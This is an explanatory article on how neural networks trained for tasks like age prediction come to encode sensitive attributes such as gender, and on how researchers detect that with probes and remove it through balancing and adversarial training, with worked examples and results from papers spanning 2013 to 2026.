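# Sensitive attributes learned from imbalanced training data, and how they are detected in and removed from a model's representations

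## How a model trained to predict age comes to encode gender

A model trained to predict one attribute of a person can also learn information about another. Engineers might train a neural network to tell from a photograph whether someone is old or young, without giving it any gender labels. A very simple program can often still predict the person's gender from the network's intermediate values. The effect tends to be stronger when the two attributes are correlated in the training photographs, as when most of the older people are men, but it does not depend entirely on that correlation.

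Gender is a sensitive attribute in this example, meaning a personal characteristic on which a model's decisions are not supposed to depend. The usual sensitive attributes are gender, age and race. Since 2013, computer scientists have looked for ways to detect such attributes inside trained models and remove them while keeping the model good at its task. They designed most of their methods to fix a failure in an earlier one. Researchers have disagreed about whether imbalanced data cause models to encode these attributes, whether models use the attributes they encode, and how much removing them reduces accuracy.

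### Encoders, representations and probes

A network of this kind has two parts, an encoder and a last layer. The encoder turns the photograph into a list of numbers, typically a few hundred or a few thousand, called the representation or embedding, h. The last layer uses a weighted sum of these numbers to predict the task label y, here 1 for old and 0 for young. Let z be the person's gender, 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. The last layer receives only h, so if h carried no information about z, the prediction could not depend on z. This is why so much of the research looks at h as well as at the model's outputs. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) sets up the problem this way.

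To find out whether h contains gender, researchers use a probe, which some papers call an attacker or a diagnostic classifier. They freeze the encoder, run faces of known gender through it, and train a small separate classifier to predict z from h alone. Then they test that classifier on new faces. If it is more accurate than guessing, the attribute has leaked, and the margin is the leakage. The baseline for guessing should account for the gender balance of the test set, because a probe that always predicts "male" scores 84% on a test set that is 84% male without extracting anything from h.

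High accuracy on a fair test shows that the information is present. Low accuracy is harder to interpret because, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, the property may be absent or the probe may be too weak to extract it. However, the survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) cites the worry that a more complex probe may infer features the network itself does not use, whereas a linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum, stays closer to what the network works with. This view has some merit because the last layer is also linear, so it could read whatever a linear probe can read from h, though it may not.

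### Imbalance and association

It is common to blame "imbalanced" data for all this, but the word covers two rather different situations.

A dataset may contain more people of one group than another. Suppose it has 400 old men, 400 young men, 100 old women and 100 young women. Men outnumber women four to one, and a model may well judge women's ages less accurately because it has fewer examples of them. But half of the men and half of the women are old, so knowing a person's gender doesn't help predict their age.

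Now take these thousand faces instead:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Young | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Each label on its own is perfectly even. The pairs are not, and gender is now a good guide to age. Researchers call this an association between y and z, and He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measure it by

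beta = P(y = 1 given z = 1) − P(y = 1 given z = 0),

the share of men who are old minus the share of women who are old. In the table that is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In the male-heavy dataset it is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A value of 1 or −1 would mean that gender settles age completely.

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) formally distinguish class imbalance (more old faces than young), attribute imbalance (more men than women) and spurious correlation (an association that holds in the training data but fails where people later use the model). They also note that real datasets often mix several of these types. In their version of CelebA, a widely used collection of celebrity photographs, the largest combination of label and attribute has 71,629 training images and the smallest 1,387.

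Counting each label separately does not reveal associations between labels. Elazar and Goldberg give the example of a collection of CVs with equal numbers of managers and non-managers, in which few of the managers and many of the non-managers are women. Even careful curation can leave combinations of labels uneven. FairFace, a set of face photographs, was meant to be balanced across race, gender and age, but in *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, Krug and Stober (2025) counted 2,972 training images of white women in their twenties and 22 of Middle Eastern women over seventy.

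### The best classifier for a thousand faces

Suppose that the thousand faces in the table offer one real cue to age, wrinkles, and that it indicates age correctly 75% of the time for both men and women. Among people of the same age, wrinkles and gender are then unrelated.

Old and young faces are equally common, so the odds that a face is old start at 1 to 1. Wrinkles appear on 75% of old faces and 25% of young ones, so seeing them multiplies the odds by 3. Men make up 80% of the old faces and 20% of the young ones, so seeing that the face is a man's multiplies the odds by 4. The odds that a man with wrinkles is old are therefore 12 to 1.

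A man without wrinkles is still more likely to be old than young. The lack of wrinkles favors "young" by 3 to 1, but gender favors "old" by 4 to 1, so the odds are 4 to 3 that he is old. This matches the counts of men without wrinkles, 100 old and 75 young. The odds are also 4 to 3 that a woman with wrinkles is young, since 100 such women are young and 75 are old.

When gender and wrinkles suggest different ages, gender is therefore the better predictor, so the most accurate classifier possible on these data labels every man old and every woman young, regardless of wrinkles. It gets 80% of the thousand faces right, against 75% for a classifier that uses wrinkles alone. On a balanced set, with 250 faces for each combination of age and gender, the wrinkle classifier still scores 75%, while the gender classifier drops to 50%, no better than chance. On a population with the opposite association,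 the gender classifier would score 20%. Training worked as intended, since the gender rule makes the fewest errors on the training data.

Yang and colleagues write the general case as a product. Let x be the whole photograph and x_core the features that truly bear on the label (here the wrinkles). Then

P(y given x) = [P(x_core given y) / P(x_core)] × [P(z given y, x_core) / P(z given x_core)] × P(y).

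Dividing this expression for "old" by the same expression for "young" gives three ratios: 3 to 1 from wrinkles, 4 to 1 from gender and 1 to 1 from the sizes of the two classes. An association between age and gender changes the gender ratio. Balancing the numbers of old and young people changes only the class-size ratio, so it does not remove the association's effect.

If the cue were right 90% of the time, its odds of 9 to 1 would outweigh the 4 to 1 odds from gender. The best classifier's yes-or-no answers would then follow the cue, but the model would still encode gender.

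### Two routes into the representation

Engineers usually train a network to reduce a loss, most often cross-entropy, which is lower the more probability the network puts on the correct label. On the thousand faces, the lowest possible loss is 1 bit per face with no information, 0.81 with wrinkles alone, 0.72 with gender alone and 0.60 with both. A network that already extracts wrinkles can therefore cut its training loss by about a quarter if its encoder also passes on gender, and training adjusts the encoder in whatever direction lowers the loss. With the 90% cue, adding gender still lowers the loss from 0.47 to 0.36, although it no longer changes any answers. It only makes the network more confident about old men and young women and less confident about everyone else.

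The model may also learn gender first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyzes a network with one part for the true feature and one for the associated feature. It proves that early in training, the associated feature's part learns faster if that feature's strength, multiplied by (2α − 1), exceeds the strength of the true feature. If α is the share of examples in which attribute and label agree, it is 0.8 for the thousand faces, and 2α − 1 is 0.6, the same number as beta. The model would then learn gender faster if gender's visual signal were more than about 1.7 times as strong as that of the wrinkles. A difference that large seems plausible for faces, though the theorem is about a simplified network.

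Gender can also enter h through pretraining, independently of the age data. Engineers seldom train an image encoder from scratch. They usually adapt one that someone else has trained on millions of other images, so h may already encode gender before training on age labels begins.

Roberts (2018), in *Quantifying the Extent to Which Popular Pre-Trained Convolutional Neural Networks Implicitly Learn*, tested this with three popular networks trained to classify ImageNet images into a thousand kinds of object, with no category for gender. Roberts ran police mugshots through them, with the hair cropped out, and trained simple classifiers on the resulting representations. The classifiers identified gender correctly 89% to 93% of the time when trained on photographs of only 200 people, and 94% to 97% of the time when trained on 8,170 people. About 84% of the people in the mugshots were men, so the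 classifiers did better than guessing, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

Newer encoders hold far more information about gender. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks*, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the frozen representations of 41 general-purpose models and tested the classifiers on people not in the training set. For most of the models, the classifiers identified gender from faces with about 99.9% accuracy. The clear exception was the Segment Anything Model (SAM), designed to trace the outlines of objects, for which accuracy ranged from 63% to 86% depending on the classifier. The task an encoder was originally trained on evidently has a large effect on how much gender information it holds.

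Krug and Stober found weaker evidence of gender encoding than Roberts did in the same three kinds of ImageNet network. The networks separated ages strongly but genders only weakly, mostly among the middle-aged. Differences in the tests make the two results easier to reconcile. Krug and Stober used a single linear probe to sort faces into 126 combinations of race, age and gender, with at most 128 images of each, which is much harder than telling men from women in uniform mugshots.

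In practice the two routes are difficult to tell apart. Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018), in *Turning a Blind Eye*, could read gender with 99% accuracy from an age network trained on skewed data, but equally well from networks for head pose and ancestry that shared its face-recognition pretraining. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If the association in the age data is to blame, then more even data should help. If gender came with the pretrained encoder, collecting more photographs of old women will not take it out, and the alternative is removal: changing the representations so that a probe can no longer predict the attribute. (Papers also speak of erasure, unlearning or debiasing.)

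### Encoded is not the same as used

An age model that encodes gender may not use it. A representation encodes gender if a probe can predict gender from it. The model uses gender if changing only the information about gender would change its predictions.

Suppose an encoder represents each of the thousand faces with two numbers, one for wrinkles (+1 if present, −1 if not) and one for gender (+1 for a man, −1 for a woman). The best last layer for the skewed data gives wrinkles a weight of 1.10 and gender a weight of 1.39, the natural logarithms of 3 and 4, and predicts "old" when the weighted sum is positive. Another last layer could give wrinkles the same weight and gender a weight of zero. Both models have the same h, so a probe for gender scores 100% on each, even though only the first model uses gender to predict age.

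A network can encode information that does not help with its task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed this with language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every main verb in the training set was in the past tense, so tense could not help with any answer. Probes still recovered tense from the trained models' representations with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Probes of models trained on an equally large sample of ordinary sentences were at most two points more accurate. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors, since accuracy dropped to between 60% and 63% when the models started from random vectors. That is still above chance, so pretraining cannot be the whole explanation.

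The experiment is a good reason not to treat a probe's score as a measure of reliance, although it tested tense, which was useless to the task by construction, whereas gender would lower the loss. Elazar and colleagues went further in 2021, removing properties from representations and observing how the model's behavior changed. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), they concluded that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance to the task. Similarly, Sharma (2026) found in *Shortcut or Overlap?* that chest X-ray models that encode sex almost perfectly relied on it for one diagnosis but not detectably for another.

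### Three measures of unfairness

Reliance is hard to establish from the inside, so much of the fairness literature looks at who gets which prediction.

Demographic parity requires the model to give a prediction equally often in each group, so that it labels the same share of men and women old. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) likens it to a stricter form of the American four-fifths rule for hiring, under which every group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. According to the same paper, the main flaw of demographic parity is that it rules out a perfect classifier whenever y and z are correlated. On the thousand faces, a perfect classifier would label 80% of the men and 20% of the women old, a difference equal to beta.

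Equalized odds avoids this. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) defines it as independence between the prediction and the attribute, given the true label. Under this definition, which a perfect classifier always satisfies, old men and old women must be equally likely to be labelled "old", and so must young men and young women.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of a class's true members that the model recognizes. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) defines the TPR gap as one gender's rate minus the other's, so the gap covers only true members of the class.

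| Classifier | Correct, the 1,000 faces | Correct, balanced faces | Men and women labeled old, the 1,000 faces | TPR gap for "old", men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender only | 80% | 50% | 100% and 0% | 100 points |
| Wrinkles only | 75% | 75% | 65% and 35% | 0 |
| Never wrong | 100% | 100% | 80% and 20% | 0 |

The wrinkle classifier is as accurate for old women as for old men and satisfies equalized odds, but it fails demographic parity by 30 percentage points. That gap hardly seems unjust when the task is guessing ages. Hiring is a less clear case, because the skew in the records may itself come from past discrimination, and a model with equal error rates would reproduce that skew.

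### Why it matters

De-Arteaga and colleagues measured the harm in hiring by training classifiers to name a person's occupation from an online biography, using 397,340 biographies and 28 occupations. They recorded gender as binary, a simplification they acknowledge leaves some people out. The larger the share of women in an occupation, the better the classifiers recognized its women relative to its men, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.86. Deleting first names and gendered pronouns weakened the pattern but did not eliminate it. They also proved that if a group is in the minority in an occupation and the model recognizes its members less often, the group's share is even smaller among the people correctly recognized. Suppose an age model found 90% of the 400 old men in the table and 60% of the 100 old women. Women are 20% of the old people in the table, but they would be only 14% of those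 the model found.

A model that relies on an association will also fail where the association does not hold. The fall in accuracy from 80% to 50% on balanced faces is a small example. It is easy to miss because a test set drawn from the same source as the training data has the same skew, so the model still scores 80% on it.

Encoding a sensitive attribute is a privacy concern even when the model doesn't use it. Hospitals have begun to share representations of medical images instead of the images themselves, and any recipient can train a probe on them. He et al. consider X-ray representations shared for diagnosing a collapsed lung, from which a recipient might work out who has a chest tube, and therefore who has had invasive treatment. However, an attribute can sometimes be predicted from the task label alone. In the thousand faces, 80% of the old people are men, so a probe tested on those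 faces could reach 80% accuracy even if h encoded only age. Elazar and Goldberg avoid this problem by training and testing their probes on balanced data. He et al. instead look for gender-like attributes among examples with the same task label, comparing old people only with old people, and call whatever a probe can still detect conditional leakage.

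## 2013 to 2018: removing gender while an age classifier is trained

When personal data come as a table, engineers can delete the gender column before training. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, explain that this is seldom enough, because if other columns depend on gender, they can still bring that information into the decisions. Photographs have no gender column to delete. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, had already proposed removing the information from the representation instead. Their algorithm looks for an h that describes each person as well as possible while hiding which group the person belongs to. It assigns people to clusters, chosen so that a person's cluster reveals nothing about the sensitive attribute.

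This approach is attractive because fairness carries over to whatever anyone later builds on h. One party can make the representation and another can train a classifier on it without considering gender. Zemel and colleagues reused their representations for other classification tasks, and *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) tested such reuse in more depth.

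Edwards and Storkey proved how much protection remains when h is only nearly free of z. For any classifier that works from h, the gap is the difference between the shares of men and women it labels "old". This gap can't exceed the gap of the best gender probe in the same family of classifiers. A probe with accuracy a on equal numbers of men and women has a gap of 2a − 1. If the best probe scores 56%, the shares of men and women labeled "old" can differ by at most 12 percentage points. If it scores 99%, they can differ by up to 98 points.

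This is a guarantee of demographic parity, so it has that criterion's drawback. In the thousand faces, wrinkles are more common among the men, so even a representation that encoded only wrinkles would leak gender. Removing every trace of gender would therefore damage the one real cue to age.

### Training against an adversary

Edwards and Storkey replaced the clusters with neural networks. One network, the encoder, produces h, while another, the adversary, learns to predict z from it. The encoder learns to make the adversary fail, so this approach is called adversarial training. The encoder could do this by giving everyone the same h, so the objective also penalizes it for errors in predicting y and in reconstructing the original input.

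The two networks take turns to learn. The encoder gets only a weak training signal if the adversary is too good, and a useless one if the adversary is too poor. Edwards and Storkey tried pausing the adversary whenever its accuracy exceeded about 90% and pausing the encoder when that accuracy fell below about 60%, which sometimes helped. They tested the method on census records, predicting income, and on hospital records, predicting readmission. The sensitive attributes were gender and race, respectively. The method did better than Zemel and colleagues' for most ways of weighing accuracy against demographic parity. Both datasets were tables. Edwards and Storkey considered removing gender from a face a harder problem and left it for future work.

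The most widely used form of adversarial training came from research on a different problem. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, wanted a network that learned from one kind of image, such as computer-generated ones, to work on another, such as real photographs. They had the adversary predict which kind an image was. With gender in place of the kind of image, their objective is

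E = (sum of L_y) − λ × (sum of L_z),

where L_y is the loss of the age classifier, L_z is the loss of the adversary and λ sets how much the second counts. The encoder and the age classifier try to make E small. The adversary tries to make it large, which it does by reducing its own loss.

Networks learn by computing a gradient, which gives the direction in which each parameter should move to change the loss fastest. If θ_e, θ_y and θ_z are the parameters of the encoder, the age classifier and the adversary, and μ is the size of a step, each step is

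θ_e ← θ_e − μ (∂L_y/∂θ_e − λ ∂L_z/∂θ_e)

θ_y ← θ_y − μ ∂L_y/∂θ_y

θ_z ← θ_z − μ ∂L_z/∂θ_z.

Only the minus sign before λ is unusual. Without it, the encoder would learn to make gender easier for the adversary to predict. Ganin and Lempitsky implemented it with a "gradient reversal layer" between the encoder and the adversary, which passes h forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass. Ordinary software can then train all three parts at once. The two sums can run over different images, so faces with a gender label but no age label can still be used to train the adversary. Edwards and Storkey took their inspiration from a longer version of this work, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015).

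Gradient reversal, though, trains the encoder to make the adversary wrong about gender. An adversary that is always wrong reveals as much about gender as one that is always right, because its answers can be reversed. The encoder should instead be trained to keep the adversary's accuracy at chance.

### Age and gender in actors' photographs

Alvi and colleagues built that aim into a method for faces in 2018. They used photographs from actors' profiles on the film site IMDb, where the women tend to be younger than the men, so gender helps predict age. The labels were poor because the people who assembled the collection had assumed that a profile photograph with a single face showed the actor, when it often showed a co-star. Some photographs were dated before the actor's birth.

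To clean the labels, Alvi and colleagues ran 150,000 of the images through Microsoft's commercial face-analysis service. They removed every image for which the service's gender estimate differed from the recorded gender or its age estimate was more than ten years from the recorded age, which left 60,000. A gender classifier scored 75% on held-out images before the cleaning and 99% after it, but part of that rise must come from filtering the test images in the same way.

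The filter may also be biased. If the service tends to underestimate women's ages, it will have discarded more women than men for looking too young. People do make this mistake. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) examines 250,249 comparisons in which crowdworkers picked the older of two faces from IMDb and Wikipedia. After the ages and genders were corrected, the comparisons showed that workers systematically took women to be younger than men of the same age.

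For testing, Alvi and colleagues set aside images with equal numbers of men and women in every age class. Beta is zero in this set, so inferring age from gender does not help a model. Most age classes covered five years, and a prediction one class off still counted as correct.

The network has an age classifier and a gender classifier, both reading the same h. The gender classifier has the usual loss,

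L_z = −log p_z,

where p_z is the probability it gives to the person's actual gender. The encoder has a different one, the confusion loss:

L_conf = −(1/K) × (log p_1 + ... + log p_K),

where K is the number of groups and p_1 to p_K are the probabilities that the gender classifier gives them. With two groups, and natural logarithms, this loss is lowest at 0.69, when the classifier gives each gender a probability of 50%. It rises to 2.31 when the classifier is 99% sure, whether it is right or wrong. Under gradient reversal, by contrast, the encoder would gain by moving the classifier from 50% to 99% sure of the wrong gender.

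Training alternates between the two losses. First the gender classifier learns to reduce L_z until it can reduce it no further with the current h. Then the encoder and the age classifier learn to reduce L_y + 0.1 × L_conf, and the cycle repeats. The steps are separate because L_z and the confusion loss, L_conf, conflict. If the gender classifier could reduce L_conf, it would predict 50% for everyone, and h could keep all its information about gender.

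The authors also gave rare classes more weight in the losses, which leaves the association between age and gender in place.

### What removal changed

Without removal, the network underestimated women's ages and mostly overestimated men's, in line with the skew of its training data. Removal lowered its score on the balanced test set from 78.9% to 78.1%, with women losing about one point and men half a point. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the ages predicted for the two genders, which is zero when two distributions are identical, fell from 0.049 to 0.027.

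More than half of the divergence remained, so "partly unlearned" would be a fairer description than Alvi and colleagues' conclusion that the network successfully unlearned gender. Some of the remaining divergence may not come from gender information. The crowdworkers' judgments suggest that the actresses in the pictures look younger than actors of the same age. If they do, even a model that estimated age only from wrinkles would give the actresses lower ages.

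In a second experiment, Alvi and colleagues trained a gender classifier and removed age instead. They made two "extreme bias" training sets, EB1 and EB2. EB1 has only women up to 30 and men over 40, while EB2 has only men up to 30 and women over 40. On the balanced test set, a classifier that judged gender purely by age would score 50%. The network scored 70% after ordinary training on EB1 and 86% with age removal. After training on EB2, it scored 62% without removal and 82% with it. These are large gains, but a gender classifier with ordinary training data reached 99%.

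The third experiment removed three attributes at once from networks for four different tasks. The table gives accuracies in percent, before and after removal. The last four columns show the accuracies of classifiers that try to recover each attribute from h.

| Network's task | Accuracy on the task | Gender | Age | Ancestry | Head pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 79 → 74 | 99 → 56 | | 83 → 25 | 66 → 24 |
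| Ancestry | 94 → 95 | 99 → 51 | 58 → 12 | | 56 → 25 |
| Gender | 99 → 99 | | 70 → 12 | 85 → 26 | 62 → 22 |
| Head pose | 84 → 84 | 99 → 57 | 68 → 12 | 88 → 39 | |
| Guessing | | 50 | 8 | 25 | 20 |

In nine of the twelve cases, removal brought the classifier to within five points of chance. Ancestry was the hardest to remove, staying 14 points above chance in the pose network. Age was the only task to lose accuracy, falling five points here compared with 0.8 when the authors removed only gender. One possible reason is that when age and gender are correlated in the training data, removing gender also removes some of the information that reveals age, such as wrinkles. But the gender network, which used the same collection of actors, lost no accuracy, so the correlation can't fully explain the loss.

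The low scores after removal also depend on the classifier used to measure them, which was the same simple kind that the encoder had learned to fool. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns that a strong classifier may still detect what a weak one misses, and researchers would soon show this with new probes.

### Did the imbalance put gender there?

Alvi and colleagues noticed that the age network's representations of men and women formed clearly separate groups, and took this as a sign that the network had learned the bias in its data. That conclusion is hard to accept, because gender was just as easy to recover from the ancestry network, whose data probably had no strong association between ancestry and gender. They had collected 14,000 photographs for that network, with roughly equal numbers of men and women, by searching for each origin together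 with the words "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl".

A more likely source is the shared face-recognition encoder. Alvi and colleagues kept its five convolutional layers, which extract visual features from the image, frozen throughout, so only the last two layers before h could adapt to the new task. Gender helps distinguish people, so a model trained to tell thousands of them apart is likely to encode it. *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (2025) similarly reports that a linear probe could predict gender from the representations of networks trained only to identify people by their bodies. The freezing also limits what "removal" means here, because the gender information remains intact in the output of the frozen layers.

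Alvi and colleagues did not train the same age network on gender-balanced faces, a comparison that would settle the matter. Even if they had, a probe that scores 99% everywhere would have left almost no room to measure an additional effect of imbalance.

The networks trained on EB1 and EB2 started from the same face-recognition model, but age and gender were associated in opposite ways in their training data. The EB1 network tended to mistake young men for women, while the EB2 network tended to mistake young women for men. The shared pretraining can't explain this reversal, but the opposite associations can. Most plausibly, face recognition supplied most of the information about the sensitive attribute, and the skewed data taught the classifier to rely on it.

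The encoded information can still be harmful. *ID2image* (2023) describes face recognition work by Dhar and colleagues, in which representations that made gender harder to predict generally also showed less gender bias when matching faces.

### Later results on the extreme splits

EB1 and EB2 became a standard test. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) rebuilt them from a larger cleaned collection, with 36,004 faces in EB1 and 16,800 in EB2. They added the reverse task, predicting age while removing gender.

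Their method reduces the mutual information between z and h, which is the amount by which knowing h reduces uncertainty about z:

I(z; h) = H(z) − H(z given h).

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The training data fix H(z), so the encoder has to raise the second term, the uncertainty about gender that remains when h is known. Kim and colleagues estimate this term from the adversary's probabilities and add gradient reversal. With two groups, uncertainty is greatest when the adversary gives each group a probability of 50%, so the encoder has the same target as with the confusion loss.

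Later papers used the same splits with different methods. *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation* (2020) introduced another way to estimate the mutual information, and its method performed about as well as that of Kim and colleagues. *Learning Bias-Invariant Representation by Cross-Sample Mutual Information Minimization* (2021) introduced CSAD, which extracts separate features for the task and the attribute and then reduces the information they share. *EnD* (2021) uses a training penalty instead of an adversary. The penalty pushes apart the representations of people who share the sensitive attribute, and draws together those of people who share a task label but differ in the attribute. *SABAF* (Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2023) edits the photograph before it reaches the classifier, for instance by adding wrinkles to young faces.

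The table shows accuracy, in percent, on the split with the opposite association. Every face in that split reverses the pairing of age and gender seen in training, so a gender classifier that used only age would score zero.

| Method | Gender: EB1, tested on EB2 | Gender: EB2, tested on EB1 | Age: EB1, tested on EB2 | Age: EB2, tested on EB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 59.9 | 57.8 | 54.3 | 48.9 |
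| Confusion loss | 63.7 | 57.3 | 66.8 | 64.2 |
| Kim and colleagues | 68.0 | 64.2 | 65.3 | 62.2 |
| *EnD* | 65.5 | 69.4 | 76.0 | 74.3 |
| CSAD | 70.4 | 68.1 | | |
| Li and colleagues | 73.1 | 69.4 | | |
| Li and colleagues, with extra data | 75.7 | 70.3 | | |

Removal helps in nearly every case, and most in predicting age without using gender. *EnD* gained 25 points on this task after training on EB2. No man and woman in EB2 are the same age, so only the part of *EnD*'s penalty that pushes representations apart can have produced this gain.

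The confusion loss improved gender classification much less in Kim and colleagues' reimplementation than in Alvi and colleagues' original experiments. On their general test set, Kim and colleagues found that it added 1.1 points after training on EB1 and 0.2 after EB2, compared with 16 and 20 originally. The test set explains some of the difference. Li and colleagues found that this set has the same skew as EB1, so a network trained on EB1 already scores 84% on it without any removal. The skew doesn't explain the EB2 result, because there the confusion loss failed even on the opposite split. The encoders probably matter more. Kim and colleagues started from a network trained on ImageNet objects, and such networks seem to separate the genders less clearly than face-recognition models do. Removing age information only helps a gender classifier if h contains better evidence of gender.

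Kim and colleagues also argue that their gains were modest because age and gender are not independent, so removing one can take away useful information about the other. Their easier test, removing color from images of digits, did not have this problem because color has nothing to do with a digit's shape.

The EB2 numbers also need care because, according to Li and colleagues, the set contains 15,056 men and 1,744 women. A classifier that called everyone a man would score 90% on it, well above every method in the table. The first column therefore mostly measures whether a network still mistakes young men for women, and gives little information about older women. The differences between the better methods are also small compared with the variation between training runs, which is two to three points for CSAD and for Li and colleagues' method.

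EB1 also poses a more basic problem, because gender determines whether a person in it is young or old. Li and colleagues proved that in a case like this, a representation with no information about the sensitive attribute has none about the task either. So if an age classifier still works on EB1 after "removal", a probe could use the same h to tell EB1's men from its women. The adversary has to be trained on some faces that don't fit EB1's pattern, such as older women, or it will penalize the encoder for real signs of age as much as for signs of gender. Alvi and colleagues' method can get these faces from a second collection of photographs, since the gender and age classifiers can be trained on different images.

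## 2018 and 2019: the attribute is still found after balancing and adversarial training

By 2018, engineers trying to keep gender out of an age model could balance the training data so that gender no longer helped to predict age, or train the encoder against an adversary. In 2018 and 2019, researchers tested both methods with new probes and could usually still detect the attribute.

### Balanced tweets

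Elazar and Goldberg trained small language networks on two tasks: judging whether a tweet with its emojis removed was positive or negative, and whether a tweet with its user names removed had mentioned another user. The gender and age labels covered 436 Twitter users, and annotators had taken them mostly from LinkedIn profiles. The race labels came from an earlier project that had estimated race from each user's location and choice of words. "Race" here therefore largely means dialect, which is unusually easy to detect from text.

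They made two versions of each dataset. In the balanced one, the attribute had no association with the task label. In the imbalanced one, one group wrote 80% of the tweets in one class and 20% in the other, which makes beta 0.6, as in the thousand faces. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of probes on the resulting representations, where guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Attribute | Balanced training data | 80/20 training data |
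|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 73.5 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5 | 73.8 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 64.0 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4 | 59.7 |

The association raised every score, by nine points in one case and hardly at all in another, but most of the leakage occurred without it.

Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested the probes on balanced tweets, so that no probe could score well by inferring the attribute from the task label. Training a probe on skewed data can also hide leakage. Suppose that, for the thousand faces, h encodes age perfectly and contains a weak cue to gender that is right 70% of the time. On the skewed faces, old age favors "man" by 4 to 1 and the cue by only 7 to 3, so the best probe uses only age and labels every old person a man. On balanced faces this probe scores 50%, even though h contains gender information. A probe trained on balanced faces gains nothing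 from age, so it uses the cue and scores 70%.

Elazar and Goldberg also probed DeepMoji, a popular encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict which of 64 emojis suits a sentence. Probes recovered race with 84.7% accuracy, gender with 67.2% and age with 67.1%, about as good as the networks they trained specifically to predict those attributes. Emoji use differs between groups, which probably explains some of this accuracy.

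### Balanced photographs

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) examined how much a model's predictions on photographs reveal about gender, beyond what the correct answers would reveal. If most of the people photographed with plates are women, even a perfect plate detector reveals something about gender.

They call this unavoidable part dataset leakage. It is the accuracy with which a classifier f can guess gender from the true labels of n images:

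λ_D = (1/n) × (number of images for which f(y) = z).

Model leakage, λ_M, is the same quantity with the model's predictions in place of the true labels. Both are raw accuracies, measured on equal numbers of men and women, so 50% means that nothing leaks. A model that makes many random mistakes leaks less simply because its answers are worse. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues flipped true labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the model's predictions. If a is that level of accuracy, bias amplification is

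Δ = λ_M(a) − λ_D(a).

They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which penalizes both missed objects and false detections. They used two datasets: COCO, whose labels name the objects in a picture, and imSitu, whose labels name the activity. To balance the datasets, they discarded images until each object or activity appeared about equally often with men and with women.

| Training set | Images | Dataset leakage, adjusted | Model leakage | Amplification | F1 |
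|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 60.53 | 70.46 | 9.93 | 53.75 |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 52.85 | 63.22 | 10.37 | 42.89 |
| imSitu, original | 24,301 | 56.46 | 76.93 | 20.47 | 40.11 |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 53.20 | 74.83 | 21.63 | 33.94 |

Amplification, the difference between model leakage and dataset leakage, stayed about the same on both datasets. On COCO, balancing reduced model leakage by seven points, but dataset leakage fell by slightly more. The result on imSitu is more discouraging, because model leakage fell by only two points. Balancing also discarded much of the data, which probably explains most of the drop in F1.

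Some of the measured amplification may come from a difference in format. Wang and colleagues computed dataset leakage from yes-or-no labels but model leakage from the model's raw scores, which carry more information. This difference applies to both the original and balanced sets, so it affects the comparison between them less than it affects the absolute size of the amplification.

Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, criticize the measure for treating a rise in bias from 0 to 0.05 like a rise from 0.90 to 0.95, although a model that introduces bias into unbiased data seems worse. They propose dividing the difference between model and dataset bias by their sum, which gives 1 in the first case and about 0.03 in the second. They also measure separately how well gender predicts the task and how well the task predicts gender, which Wang and colleagues' single number does not distinguish.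 Their third criticism is that the result depends heavily on the classifier used to guess gender, but Wang and colleagues' own check gives this little support, since seven variants of that classifier put model leakage on COCO between 68.5% and 71.0%.

### Features that nobody labeled

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a dataset can be balanced only for things that someone has labeled. Their example is cooking. Suppose a dataset has pictures of 100 men and 100 women cooking, and 100 of each doing something else. Children, whom nobody labeled, appear with 60 of the women and 40 of the men who are cooking, and with 30 of the women and 10 of the men who are not. A child is present in half of the cooking pictures and a fifth of the rest, so a model can improve its predictions by treating children as a sign of cooking. If it relied only on whether a child was present, it would predict cooking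 for 45% of the women and 25% of the men, although the true share is 50% for both.

There is good evidence that such features are common. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022), a classifier could still tell men's pictures from women's in COCO when a rectangle completely covered the person. Given a random picture of each gender, it ranked the two in the right order 70.8% of the time (its AUC), compared with 50% by chance. On OpenImages, another large collection, the AUC was 63.0%. Portraits contain fewer background objects, but neckties, make-up and hairstyles could also reveal gender in an age dataset.

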